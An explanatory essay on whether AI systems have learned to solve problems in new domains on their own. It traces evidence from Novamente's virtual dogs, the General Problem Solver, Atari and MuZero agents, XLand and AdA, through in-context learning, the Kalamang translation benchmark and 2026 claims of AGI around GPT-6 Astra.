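# Has AI learned to solve problems in new domains on its own, and what would show it?

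## What is being asked, and the virtual dog that learned to fetch

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do well at many things their builders prepared them for. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system can also meet an unfamiliar kind of task, work out the goal and learn to reach it, when nobody built, trained or coached it for that task. For example, a dog that has learned to fetch a ball might, a few weeks later, start playing hide-and-seek with the children of the house, taking turns hiding and searching, though nobody taught it the game. Some real animals can play hide-and-seek with people. The dispute is over whether a computer program has ever done anything comparable, and what evidence would settle it.

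A *task* is a goal together with the situation in which the learner must reach it. In fetch, the goal is always to get the ball to the owner's feet. The dog has one role, the ball is usually in plain sight, and praise follows within seconds. Hide-and-seek, by contrast, has two roles with opposite goals, and the players swap roles. The dog also has to learn to hide, which depends on what the other player can see. Hiding behind the sofa works if the seeker is by the door, but not if the seeker is by the window. A dog that hides well also gets little feedback, because the person who would praise it can't find it.

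A *new domain* is a family of tasks whose rules, objects or goals nobody has built or trained the system to handle. Fetching a different ball or playing in a bigger garden is still the dog's old domain, but hide-and-seek is probably a new one. That depends on the dog's *priors*, which are whatever a system has from design, evolution or earlier training before the test begins.

### Novamente's dogs

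A dog like this one once existed, at least in its fetching. In March 2008 Novamente, a company in Washington DC, was demonstrating a virtual dog controlled by an AI program. It planned to release such pets later that year in online worlds like Second Life, where people move about as animated figures called avatars. Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues presented the work in *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents* (2008) at the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence in Memphis. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that could handle a wide variety of goals instead of one specialised job.) *Virtual pets that can learn* (2010) has the plainest description of a lesson. It is a blog's copy of an article that Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008) credits to New Scientist.

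The owner began a lesson by typing a message such as "I am going to teach you to sit", which signalled to the program that a new behaviour called "sit" was coming. The owner's avatar then sat down, and the dog copied some of what the avatar did. The program had no information yet about which parts mattered, and in the demonstration the dog lay down instead of sitting. The dog tried several more times with variations, and the program repeated adjustments that seemed to bring a "good dog" and avoided those that brought a "bad dog", until the dog sat.

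Novamente also planned to pool what the pets learned. Each dog would have its own "brain", but the company's servers would combine knowledge from all of them, so that once one dog had mastered a trick, others could learn it more easily. In 2008 the company was still promising this for a future product. Pooling matters for the hide-and-seek story because a dog could then take up a game its own owner had never taught it, after someone else's dog had learned it.

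The program began its lessons with a good deal already built in or supplied. Second Life gave it the three-dimensional coordinates of objects, so it could recognise its teacher's legs from their geometry, whereas a physical robot has to pick them out in a camera image, where their apparent shape changes with every movement and viewing angle. Goertzel programmed it to map the teacher's leg movements onto the dog's own legs, and the dog adjusted for the difference in size and shape through variation and praise. The programmers also put in the drive for praise, along with hunger, thirst, some random movement and exploration. Digital Trends listed further preset goals, including exercise, novelty and avoiding danger, and described the system as a combination of hard-coded behaviours and reasoning about original ways to meet its goals.

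The coordinates would be an awkward prior for hide-and-seek. A program that receives positions, rather than a view from a particular place, has no obvious use for the idea of being out of sight. Seeking would be trivial unless the software withheld the coordinates of things behind walls. Reasoning about other players was a separate engineering project at the time, run by a different group. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Bringing Second Life To Life* (2008) announced work on characters that would have beliefs and reason about the beliefs of others.

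Goertzel said in 2008 that the dogs had learned to play fetch, kick a ball, dribble, fake a shot and dance a simple series of moves, all by watching a teacher. The program could also learn without a lesson. It recorded everything that happened while the dog explored, then searched the record for sequences that seemed to predict a satisfied goal. In the article's example, a dog touches its bowl when a person walks in because this makes food more likely. Goertzel also claimed that owners could teach the dogs almost anything, even things the programmers had never imagined. Deb Roy, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, liked the ideas but asked what results showed progress over similar attempts by others.

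### What learning to fetch amounted to

A partial answer came five years later. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013), in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, describe the machinery of a later version, built on an open-source AI framework called OpenCog. There a trick is a small computer program, and learning the trick is a search for the right program. The search method is hillclimbing: start with a candidate, make small changes to it, adopt a change that scores better, and go back to an earlier candidate when the changes stop helping. Each candidate *p* gets a value:

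fitness(*p*) = score(*p*) × penalty(*p*), where penalty(*p*) = exp(−*a* × log(*b* × |*A*| + e) × |*p*|)

The score measures how closely the dog's behaviour under the program resembles the teacher's demonstration. The penalty depends on the program's length, |*p*|, and on the number of different symbols available for writing it, |*A*|. The constant *a* sets how harsh the penalty is, *b* sets how much it increases with the number of symbols, and e is about 2.718. Longer programs are therefore penalised exponentially more. Without the penalty, the search can quickly settle on a long string of actions that reproduces the demonstration but misses the logic the teacher wanted to convey. The same failure comes up in arguments about much later systems.

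The right program for fetch is short: go to the ball, grab it, go to the owner, drop it. All four steps are ready-made actions, so the dog had to learn which ones to use and in what order, but not how to grab.

The team also had to limit which objects and conditions the search covered. A bird that flies past during a lesson may be irrelevant, or it may be what the owner wants the dog to bark at. The team chose the relevant objects using rules they call fairly crude, which they had to tune by hand to suit the virtual world. An automatic filter also dropped conditions that hardly varied during the lesson. It used the entropy formula *H*(*q*) = −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of the time the condition holds. With logarithms to base 2, a condition that is true half the time has an entropy of 1. "The bird is near the owner", if true 1% of the time, has an entropy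 of about 0.08, so the filter might well discard it. The programmers had specified the list of possible conditions in advance. To learn to hide, a dog would need something like "the seeker can see me", either on that list or built from conditions on it.

Goertzel and colleagues report that, with these aids, tricks that would otherwise have taken several hours or days of computation took seconds or minutes. This held for every trick they had tried, without retuning the penalty. This is decent evidence that the system could learn new tasks, but the tasks were all pet tricks, and people had prepared the world and the available actions. They also write that they had not yet experimented enough to understand the method's limits well. They had hardly tested correction, in which the teacher interrupts a wrong movement partway through. Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues write in *A General Intelligence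 Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing* that they did not intend the PetBrain, the software that ran these later dogs, as AGI at the level of a human or even an animal.

The move from fetch to hide-and-seek is therefore an illustration, with no experiment cited here to support it. The developers come closest to it in the 2013 book, where they raise the possibility that a pet that had learned to hunt for Easter eggs would learn hide-and-seek relatively easily. Similarly, a pet that could play tag would easily pick up freeze tag. Both suggestions assume that the system's inference component would draw on what the pet already knew. Egg hunting is also much better preparation than fetch because it already involves looking for concealed things, though not hiding. Even a pet that learned hide-and-seek relatively easily might still have been given lessons in it.

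The remark is about *transfer*, the help or harm that learning one task brings to learning another. For example, a strong fetching habit could make it harder for a dog to learn hide-and-seek, because the dog might leave its hiding place to bring the seeker a ball.

### Two abilities that can come apart

The pet story combines general problem solving with learning in a new domain. General problem solving means reaching goals across many kinds of problem with one system, whether or not the system learns anything lasting. Learning in a new domain means getting better at an unfamiliar kind of task through experience. Descriptions of AGI from the same period tend to include both as requirements. According to *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), a summary of Goertzel's views from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an AGI has to achieve a variety of complex goals and transfer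 what it has learned in one context to another. The website UgoTrade, reporting on the same plans, added that such a system should understand what the problem is, whereas ordinary programs only solve problems that programmers pose. For the dog, that would mean recognizing that a game is being played.

Either ability can exist without the other. A program with a powerful search procedure could play fetch, hide-and-seek and chess from its first day if someone gave it the rules of each game. If it still played exactly the same way after a thousand games, it would have learned nothing. Novamente's dog was closer to the opposite case. It learned new behaviours, but they were all of one sort and mostly came from one sort of lesson.

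Making learning last is a further difficulty, because a dog can forget how to fetch while it learns hide-and-seek. *Continual learning* is learning one task after another while keeping the old skills and using them to help with new tasks.

### Terms for newer systems and their tests

Most of the systems now in dispute are neural networks. The dogs stored what they learned as a collection of small programs, but a neural network stores it in *weights*, numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed in use. The first and largest stage of training, on a huge body of text and other data, is *pretraining*. That data almost certainly includes many descriptions of hide-and-seek, so a game that would have been new to Novamente's dog may not be new to a pretrained model, even if the model has never played it.

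A model can also improve at a task by using information from the current session, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. Given a game's rules and ten rounds of practice, a model may play the tenth round better than the first. The improvement is lost when the session ends unless something outside the model has kept a record. Keeping that record is one job of the *harness*, the software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Some harnesses do little more than connect the model to the game. Others contain much of their author's knowledge of how to win, which makes it hard to tell whether the model or the author solved the problem.

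In a *held-out test*, the organisers keep the test material secret from the system and its developers. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) reports that the Animal-AI Testbed, a set of tasks in a simulated arena that draws on research into animal cognition, began as a held-out test and became the basis of a competition in 2020. Once such tasks are public, later systems may train on them. *Contamination* is the presence of test material, or close variants of it, in the training data. It can make a good score misleading, because the system may be recalling answers it was trained on rather than showing that it has learned to solve the problem.

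*ARC-AGI*, a series of puzzle and game tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, is meant to measure learning on unfamiliar tasks. One measure used for games is *action efficiency*, or how few actions a learner needs to complete a task compared with people new to it. If newcomers finish a game in 30 moves and a system takes 300, the system has also finished the game but learned it more slowly. A test can also reach *saturation*, when the best systems score so high that their results no longer distinguish them.

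### Four explanations for one dog

Suppose the virtual dog plays hide-and-seek well. Somebody may have programmed it to, though not necessarily with a complete set of rules. If the dog had a ready-made action such as "go where the owner can't see you", it would have about as much left to work out as it had with fetch.

The dog may instead have already trained on the game. Even if its owner never mentioned hide-and-seek, another owner may have, and the servers may have passed the result along. Earlier training may also have included a game so similar that the dog had little left to learn. For a language model, pretraining raises the same suspicion on a much larger scale.

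Coaching is different because the help arrives during the game. The owner calls "warmer" and "colder", praises each step towards the curtain, or restarts the round whenever the dog wanders off. Everyone watching may believe the dog is managing alone. With a current AI model, the coach may be whoever wrote the harness.

The remaining explanation is that the dog learned the game. On this account, it started without knowing how to play, worked out from what happened that being found ends the round and switches the roles, and got better at hiding and seeking with practice. It would still have had priors, as every learner does, and having learned to fetch might have helped. The explanations can also be combined, since a programmer could have written the hiding behavior while the dog learned to seek from experience. Because the dog's play could look the same in every case, an observer would need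 to know its history and try controlled changes to the game to tell the explanations apart.

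## Earlier systems said to learn new tasks

### The General Problem Solver

Claims of general problem solving are nearly as old as AI research. In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, created a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* followed at the end of 1958. The claim that GPS was general rested on a separation, new at the time, between the strategy for solving problems and the knowledge about a particular problem. In principle, someone could put in a new problem without changing the strategy.

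The strategy was *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operation that reduces that sort of difference. If the situation doesn't yet meet the operation's conditions, meeting them becomes a smaller goal, which the program works on first.

An educational web page, *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, reproduces part of a run on a small logic puzzle. The program had to turn one formula into another, "(Q or P) and R", using a given set of rewriting rules. It rejected one rule because using it meant first removing a difference no easier than the one it was already working on. Another rule produced "(P or Q) and R", whose left-hand part had the right letters in the wrong order. The program made fixing that part its next goal, applied a rule that swaps the two sides, and reached the target formula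 at its sixteenth goal.

GPS solved the puzzle without learning anything from it. People had already written the puzzle as formulas, supplied the rules, and specified which rules help with which differences. GPS could in principle tackle a wide range of problems once somebody had put them into a suitable formal language. It never solved real-world problems, where putting the problem into that form is often the hard part.

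Before GPS could play hide-and-seek, a person would have to list the possible positions and moves, a difference such as "the seeker can see me," and the moves that remove that difference. By then the person would have worked out most of what the game is about.

### One algorithm for many Atari games

The next systems needed much less preparation of this kind. In 2013, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London AI company, published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Reinforcement learning* means learning by trial and error from rewards, and the reward here was the score in games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the 1980s. The program received the screen's pixels and the score, and nobody told it what a ball or a bat was.

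The method, deep Q-learning, trains a neural network to estimate a number Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, training moves the estimate towards

*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If hitting the ball in Breakout leads to a broken brick a second later, the value of the brick gradually spreads back to the movement that got the bat into place. The program also stored its experiences and trained on random samples from the store, so it could use the same experience more than once.

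A larger version followed in 2015. According to *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), which replicated the work, this version used the same network design and settings for every game, beat earlier reinforcement learning methods on nearly all of them, and scored better than human players on most. This was a strong result for the algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

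A second doubt was how far the results depended on assumptions built into the network's structure, which Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) examined in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a network for images typically treats a shape in a similar way wherever it appears on the screen, which is useful in a game full of moving objects. Liang and colleagues built such assumptions into much simpler, linear representations, and their title describes the resulting play as state of the art. Their work suggests that some of the credit for learning to see the games belonged to the network's designers, though it doesn't show that the Atari player learned nothing.

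DeepMind's MuZero extended the approach to board games. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaZero, had used the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) to plan its moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero planned without using the rules. MuZero turned the board or screen into an internal state, then predicted how each possible action would change that state, what reward would follow, and which moves looked promising. It searched ahead through these predictions instead of real positions. It was superhuman at all three board games and outperformed earlier systems on Atari.

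Learning a game's dynamics from play is much closer to what the dog in the story has to do than anything in GPS. But DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each game, so a copy that had mastered Go was no better prepared for chess than an untrained one.

### OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, published in September 2019 by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, describes agents (programs that act in an environment) that learned to play hide-and-seek. Teams of hiders and seekers played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps, and learned by reinforcement from the game's simple objective.

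Each team's progress gave the other a new problem, so the opponents took the place of a teacher. When hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, seekers had to find a way in and learned to use ramps to get over obstacles. Baker and colleagues identified six such phases of strategy. Nobody had programmed the agents to build shelters or climb ramps.

The agents developed these inventions over a very large number of games of hide-and-seek, the first and only game they trained on. The dog in the story comes to hide-and-seek after learning something else. OpenAI also chose the agents' objective and supplied the boxes and ramps. The results are good evidence that competition can produce strategies nobody planned, but little evidence of what the agents would have done with a different game.

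Baker and colleagues proposed a set of small tests comparing agents that had played hide-and-seek with agents that had trained on a form of curiosity and with networks that had no previous training. The comparison involved *fine-tuning*, which is further training on the new task, and can show whether hide-and-seek gave an agent a head start. But an agent that needs its developers to arrange more training hasn't taken up the new task by itself.

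### XLand: training on a generator of games

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) also complained that game-playing agents could often play only the games they had trained on, and that changing the goal could make them fail completely. They tried to fix this by training one agent on so many games that it would have to learn something more general. No one could write that many games by hand, so they built a generator called XLand.

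Each XLand task combines a world, a game and some other players. The world is a simulated three-dimensional landscape of floors and ramps, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Even a small world of nine tiles by nine has more than 10^16 possible layouts. A player sees the world from its own position, can carry objects, and has one of two gadgets. One gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other removes an object or player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting point.

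The game gives each player a goal. The generator builds goals out of statements that are either true or false at any moment, using four relations: near, on, see and hold. "I am holding the purple sphere" is one such statement, and there are 212 in all. Up to three statements joined by "and" make an option, and a goal can offer up to three options joined by "or". For example, a player might have to

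(hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere) or (see the opponent and be near a black cube).

With about 200 statements, this scheme allows more than 10^37 different two-player games. A player earns one point for every time step in which its goal is true. A round lasts two minutes in real time and has 900 steps, so the maximum score is 900.

Most random tasks would have taught the agent little, because they were too easy or too hard. Throughout training, an automatic system therefore tried out each proposed task before using it. It accepted a task only if the agent rarely scored highly, the agent reliably did better than random actions, and random actions didn't score well. Stooke and colleagues trained populations of agents on these tasks, copying the more successful agents and adjusting the thresholds for accepting tasks. They trained five generations, each of which began by imitating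 the best agent of the one before. In one experiment without task selection, the score at the low end of the agent's range fell by about 65%.

Agents in the final generation played about 700,000 different games over 200 billion training steps, or roughly 850 years of play at the speed of the game.

### What success without further training meant

DeepMind then tested the final agent *zero-shot* on games it hadn't trained on, meaning that its weights stayed fixed and it got no practice rounds. The agent received a description of its goal in the same formal language used in training. It never had to work out what was wanted, which explains much of the hide-and-seek result. It still had to work out how to achieve the goal in an unfamiliar world, without knowing the other players' goals. It also couldn't see its score, so it had to judge from its view of the world whether it had succeeded.

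There were two sets of tests. The generator produced the larger one, which had 1,678 pairings of a world with a game, each played with seven different partners or opponents. The software rejected any training game that matched a test game, even if only the colours of the objects differed. Researchers wrote the other set of 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek, capture the flag and king of the hill.

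The main result was that the agent scored in every generated test task that a human could solve. Scoring required only one rewarded time step out of 900. The agent scored in 95% of the test tasks when those the researchers judged impossible were included.

They also reported the agent's score on each game as a percentage of the best result their trained agents could reach. The median was 112%, and the tenth percentile was 82%. These are good scores across a wide range of games, but they are relative to other agents, not people.

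On the 42 hand-written tasks, the agent averaged 585 points, at least 65% of what perfect play would earn, but it never scored on six of them. The tasks vary in difficulty, and one rewards a player just for staying where it starts.

### How far away was hide-and-seek?

XLand defines hide-and-seek by two goals, "I see the opponent" for the seeker and "the opponent does not see me" for the hider. The final agent played both roles recognisably. As hider, it moved away from the other player and often went up a ramp to the far side of a platform, so that the seeker had to go around. As seeker, it found the other player and then followed closely. An agent from the previous generation moved somewhat at random as hider, and as seeker it stood still once it had the hider in view.

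Stooke and colleagues also saved 13 copies of the agent at different points in its final training and had every copy play every other in 1,000 worlds. The later copies were better at both hiding and seeking, although none had trained on the game or against one another. Skills from other games had evidently transferred to this one, and the systems of 2013 to 2019 had not shown comparable transfer across so many games.

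The new game still closely resembled the old ones, with the same controls, physics, building blocks and language for goals. According to the XLand paper, the agent had trained on games in which its goal was to see the other player, while the other player had a different goal. The researchers had kept only the full pairing of the two goals out of training. XLand's designers had also supplied a condition for whether one player can see another, which a Novamente dog would have needed for hiding.

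The rules also differed from those of children's hide-and-seek. The seeker earns points for every moment the hider is in view, so finding the hider doesn't end the round. The seeker scores more by continuing to follow, which makes the game partly a chase. The players also don't swap roles during a round. An agent could do well without understanding much of what children mean by hide-and-seek.

A few tests differed more from the training games. In one, the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through a round, which had never happened in training, and the agent did almost as well as when it started a round with the new goal. In another, they placed the target on a high floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation their world generator could not produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up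 it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have had a general habit of moving things around when nothing else worked.

Other hand-written tasks exposed assumptions the agent had learned from the generated training tasks. Training worlds never contained a place a player couldn't escape. When the researchers put a chasm between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and stayed there. It also failed when it had to build several ramps. In another task, the agent needed to lead a second player, programmed to follow it, onto a particular floor. People can work this out after a little experimenting, but the agent didn't experiment with the other player's behaviour and never scored.

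The agent could learn to lead the follower if its developers trained it some more. They fine-tuned it on a selection of the hand-written tasks for 100 million steps each, with these average results as a share of the 900-point limit:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task | 9% |
| General agent, no further training | 39% |
| General agent after fine-tuning | 77% |

The earlier training clearly helped, because training from scratch failed on most of these tasks. Fine-tuning on a single task took about 30 minutes of computing, but its 100 million steps equal about five months of continuous play in game time, longer than a child would need to discover that a friend is following them.

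### AdA: learning within a few trials

XLand's agent mostly applied what it had already learned, whereas DeepMind's next system, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), had to learn during the test. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) claimed that AdA could adapt to new problems in a simulated 3D world "as quickly as humans".

"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" added hidden rules to XLand. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player must hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates it from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects the player needs. The player can't deduce which pair is right, so it has to try one and remember what happened.

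AdA got several attempts, or trials, at each task. Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world reset to its starting state, but AdA kept its memory of earlier trials. Its weights didn't change, so this was in-context learning. AdA acquired this ability through *meta-reinforcement learning*, which means training on a huge variety of tasks with repeated trials so that the network learns to use its memory to improve. The main single-player agent's pool of training tasks held 25 billion combinations of world and game. An automatic curriculum again favoured tasks at the edge of what the agent could do.

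AdA did better with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 generated test tasks. In Wrong Pair Disappears, it typically spent the first trial or two trying combinations, then repeated the successful one and gathered the objects more efficiently. This resembles what the dog in the story does over an afternoon, whereas the Atari players improved only through long training.

AdA could also learn from a demonstration, even though its training had never included any. When a more expert agent controlled its character for the first trial, AdA did better on the remaining trials than it did without the demonstration, but it didn't match what it had been shown.

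Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 hand-written tasks. Both the people and AdA improved over successive trials, at roughly similar rates. The researchers report that some players had trouble with lag, which may have lowered their scores. Neither side was new to this sort of game, since the players had first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works, and AdA had trained for 100 billion steps. The result supports a claim about how quickly a learner improves at tasks in XLand once it knows that world well. The experiment didn't test how quickly AdA would get used to another kind of world.

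Bauer and colleagues trained a single system that handled all these tasks. That was a good answer to the objection sceptics could raise about the Atari players, that the algorithm was general but the trained system wasn't. The remaining objection, which also applied to most of the XLand results, is that the new tasks came from the same generator as the old ones. They drew the 1,000 test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, though they kept the particular games and world layouts separate. The hidden rule was new each time, but AdA had spent its whole training discovering rules of that type.

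Even how long AdA could keep learning depended on its training. Agents trained with up to six trials per task stopped improving after 13 trials. Agents trained with up to 24 trials and given a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour. AdA also lost its memory when it moved to another task, so nothing it had found out in one game could help with the next.

Any test in a simulator shares something with the training, and people bring years of experience with real objects to XLand, so the shared generator alone is not a good reason to dismiss every result of this sort. Networks of the same size also did better on test tasks after training on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, which is some evidence that a wider range of training tasks produces a better learner. An optimist can reasonably expect a still broader generator to produce still broader learning, though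 a sceptic can answer that the developers are widening the old domain each time and the agent isn't leaving it.

One of the hand-written tasks, Spacer Tool, gives the sceptic some support. The player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which rarely comes up in XLand's generated tasks. People could solve it after their practice session, but AdA could not. In early tests on a selection of tasks, AdA sometimes did remarkably well after watching a person play, but "Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" concludes that demonstrations couldn't overcome the limits of the tasks AdA had trained on.

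## The case that it has been achieved

AdA could work out a hidden rule within a trial or two, but only in a kind of world it had trained on for 100 billion steps. Large language models, the pretrained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem much less limited. They can often make a competent attempt at a task described in ordinary words, even one their developers never thought of. Some researchers have concluded that AI already has the generality earlier systems lacked.

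Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, put this view forward in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They granted that the models of the day invented scholarly citations and got simple sums wrong. But ENIAC, a computer from 1945, was also slow and unreliable, and people still recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They argued that language models were likewise already general, because they "perform competently even on novel tasks they were not trained for".

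The essay says models are general in five ways: the topics they cover, the tasks they do, the media they handle, the languages they use and their "instructability", meaning in-context learning. The first four could come from very broad training alone. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that a system trained on many tasks is still narrow if engineers had to envision each one, which is close to the sceptic's complaint about XLand. Their case for learning in a new domain therefore depends on instructability.

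They also limited the claim to information tasks that people can do, that someone can pose and answer in language, and that have measurable results. This excludes hide-and-seek in a garden, but not a version played in text.

In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) puts the date even earlier, at OpenAI's 2020 paper on its model GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Every earlier landmark system did the one thing its builders had trained it for, whereas GPT-3 could take on a wide range of language tasks after seeing a few examples. The results were surprising, but GPT-3 beat models trained specifically for those tasks on some and trailed them on others, so Sloan's claim that it beat them is too strong.

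### Learning a rule from three examples

Suppose someone invents an operation called "zub" and gives a model three cases:

zub(2, 5) = 9

zub(4, 3) = 11

zub(6, 1) = 13

The person then asks for zub(3, 10). After the first case, zub might mean adding the two numbers and then adding 2, multiplying them and subtracting 1, or doubling the first and adding the second. The case zub(4, 3) = 11 rules out the first rule, which would give 9. The case zub(6, 1) = 13 rules out the second, which would give 5. The third rule fits all three cases, so the answer is 16. Countless more complicated rules also fit, so the learner needs a preference for simple ones as well. Novamente's programmers gave their dog that preference through the penalty on long programs, but a language model has to acquire it in training.

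The model receives the examples and the question as a single text, divided into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and revises the lists layer by layer. In most current models, a mechanism called attention lets the network use the earlier examples when it processes the question. The network then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. With only the first example, it might give 15 and 29 about the same probability as 16, but with all three, a capable model should strongly favour 16. Newer models can also write out possible rules and check them before answering. The weights stay the same throughout, and without the examples the model has no information about what zub means.

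People who hold this view count this as learning because the examples improve the model's answers to cases it hasn't seen. Someone made up the word "zub", so the model can't be recalling it from pretraining. Sometimes a description is enough, without examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some, such as "give" and "take". They think in-context learning extends a model's range from what its training data contained "to anything that can be described".

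This is a good argument, but a new rule isn't necessarily a new domain. Pretraining data contains many number puzzles, so a model may be good at solving this kind of puzzle before it is given zub. AdA's hidden rules raised the same problem. It is less serious for language models, because nobody had to build a generator of zub-like tasks for them, but it remains.

In-context learning also ends with the session. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considers it a detail whether a model stores memories in its weights or writes them as notes in a scratchpad. He said so in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), when asked whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously. On this view, the test is whether the whole system can learn from its user and adapt. Brockman added that notes had already worked "unreasonably far" beyond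 what people expected two years earlier. Critics who think it matters that the weights stay fixed would reject counting the notes as part of the system that learns.

### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Zub takes a minute to learn, but a much harder test of in-context learning uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues introduced the test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). The model has to translate between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a bilingual word list and a small set of example sentences.

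*Cartridges* (2025), which uses the same test, describes materials that include 375 sentence pairs in the two languages. The grammar comes in several sizes because the whole book was too long for many models to process at once. The medium version has about 50,000 tokens and includes an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the word list. A version of about 100,000 tokens contains the chapters that Tanzer and colleagues thought most useful for translation.

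They scored translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how far the short strings of characters in a translation match those in a reference translation. They also had a person learn from the same materials:

| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person using the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

An earlier model translated less well than a person who had learned Kalamang from the same grammar materials, especially when writing Kalamang. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model, given those materials, translated from English to Kalamang about as well as a person had. This was excellent evidence for the view that AI can already solve problems in new domains on its own, because the language was almost entirely absent from the model's pretraining data, the material was far too complex for a simple trick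 to work, and the person had the same help.

Later in 2024, Aycock, Stap and colleagues found that almost all the improvement came from the book's example sentences and their translations, rather than from its explanations of grammar (*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*). They also got comparable results by fine-tuning a conventional translation model.

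That undermines the most striking description of the result, that a model read a grammar and applied its rules. But the model still learned from the example sentences, which were in a language it hardly knew. They made it better at translating other sentences, which is what in-context learning is supposed to do. A defender can also point out that human learners depend heavily on examples. Still, matching new sentences to similar old ones is easier than applying a stated rule, and the fine-tuning result shows that an ordinary translation system can do about as well.

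Newer studies use Kalamang to look for ways to help a model retain what it has read. *Cartridges* has the model study a long text in advance to produce a compact representation that it can use instead of the full text. *SIEVE* (2026) tries to move knowledge from written material into the model's weights. It divides the Kalamang materials into groups of word translations, single grammar rules and example sentences, and leaves out sample questions to avoid leaking the test. Even so, the test has been in use since 2023, so a high score from a 2026 model would be weaker evidence that it had learned a language new to it.

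### The claims and the mathematics of 2026

By 2026 people who ran AI companies were making the claim too. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as expecting people to date the creation of AGI to "about this time". In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the release, he was vaguer, and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

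Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a research organisation, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither executive gave a definition or a test. Both also run companies that gain if customers and investors believe them, so these announcements add little to the case by themselves.

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions, called skills, to show its models the right way to do things at the company. He said a number of these now made Astra perform worse, because it could find better ways by itself. This is an insider's report without figures, and Astra was doing office and programming work, which is hardly a new domain for it. But it does suggest that some of the instructions earlier models needed had become unnecessary.

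The evidence from mathematics is stronger. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In the same month, OpenAI presented a proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it.

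These results are a good answer to critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning they only recombine patterns from their training data. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that if these critics were right, the models would fail on truly new problems. A model can't copy a proof that nobody has found. A critic could still say that the model recombined known methods, but human mathematicians do a lot of that too.

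The results show more about general problem solving than about learning in a new domain. Mathematics is a large part of current models' training. A mathematics problem also states what to prove or find, so a model doesn't have to discover the goal, as the dog would in hide-and-seek. Solving one problem also doesn't show that the model will do better on the next, since it could solve them all with abilities it had before it saw the first.

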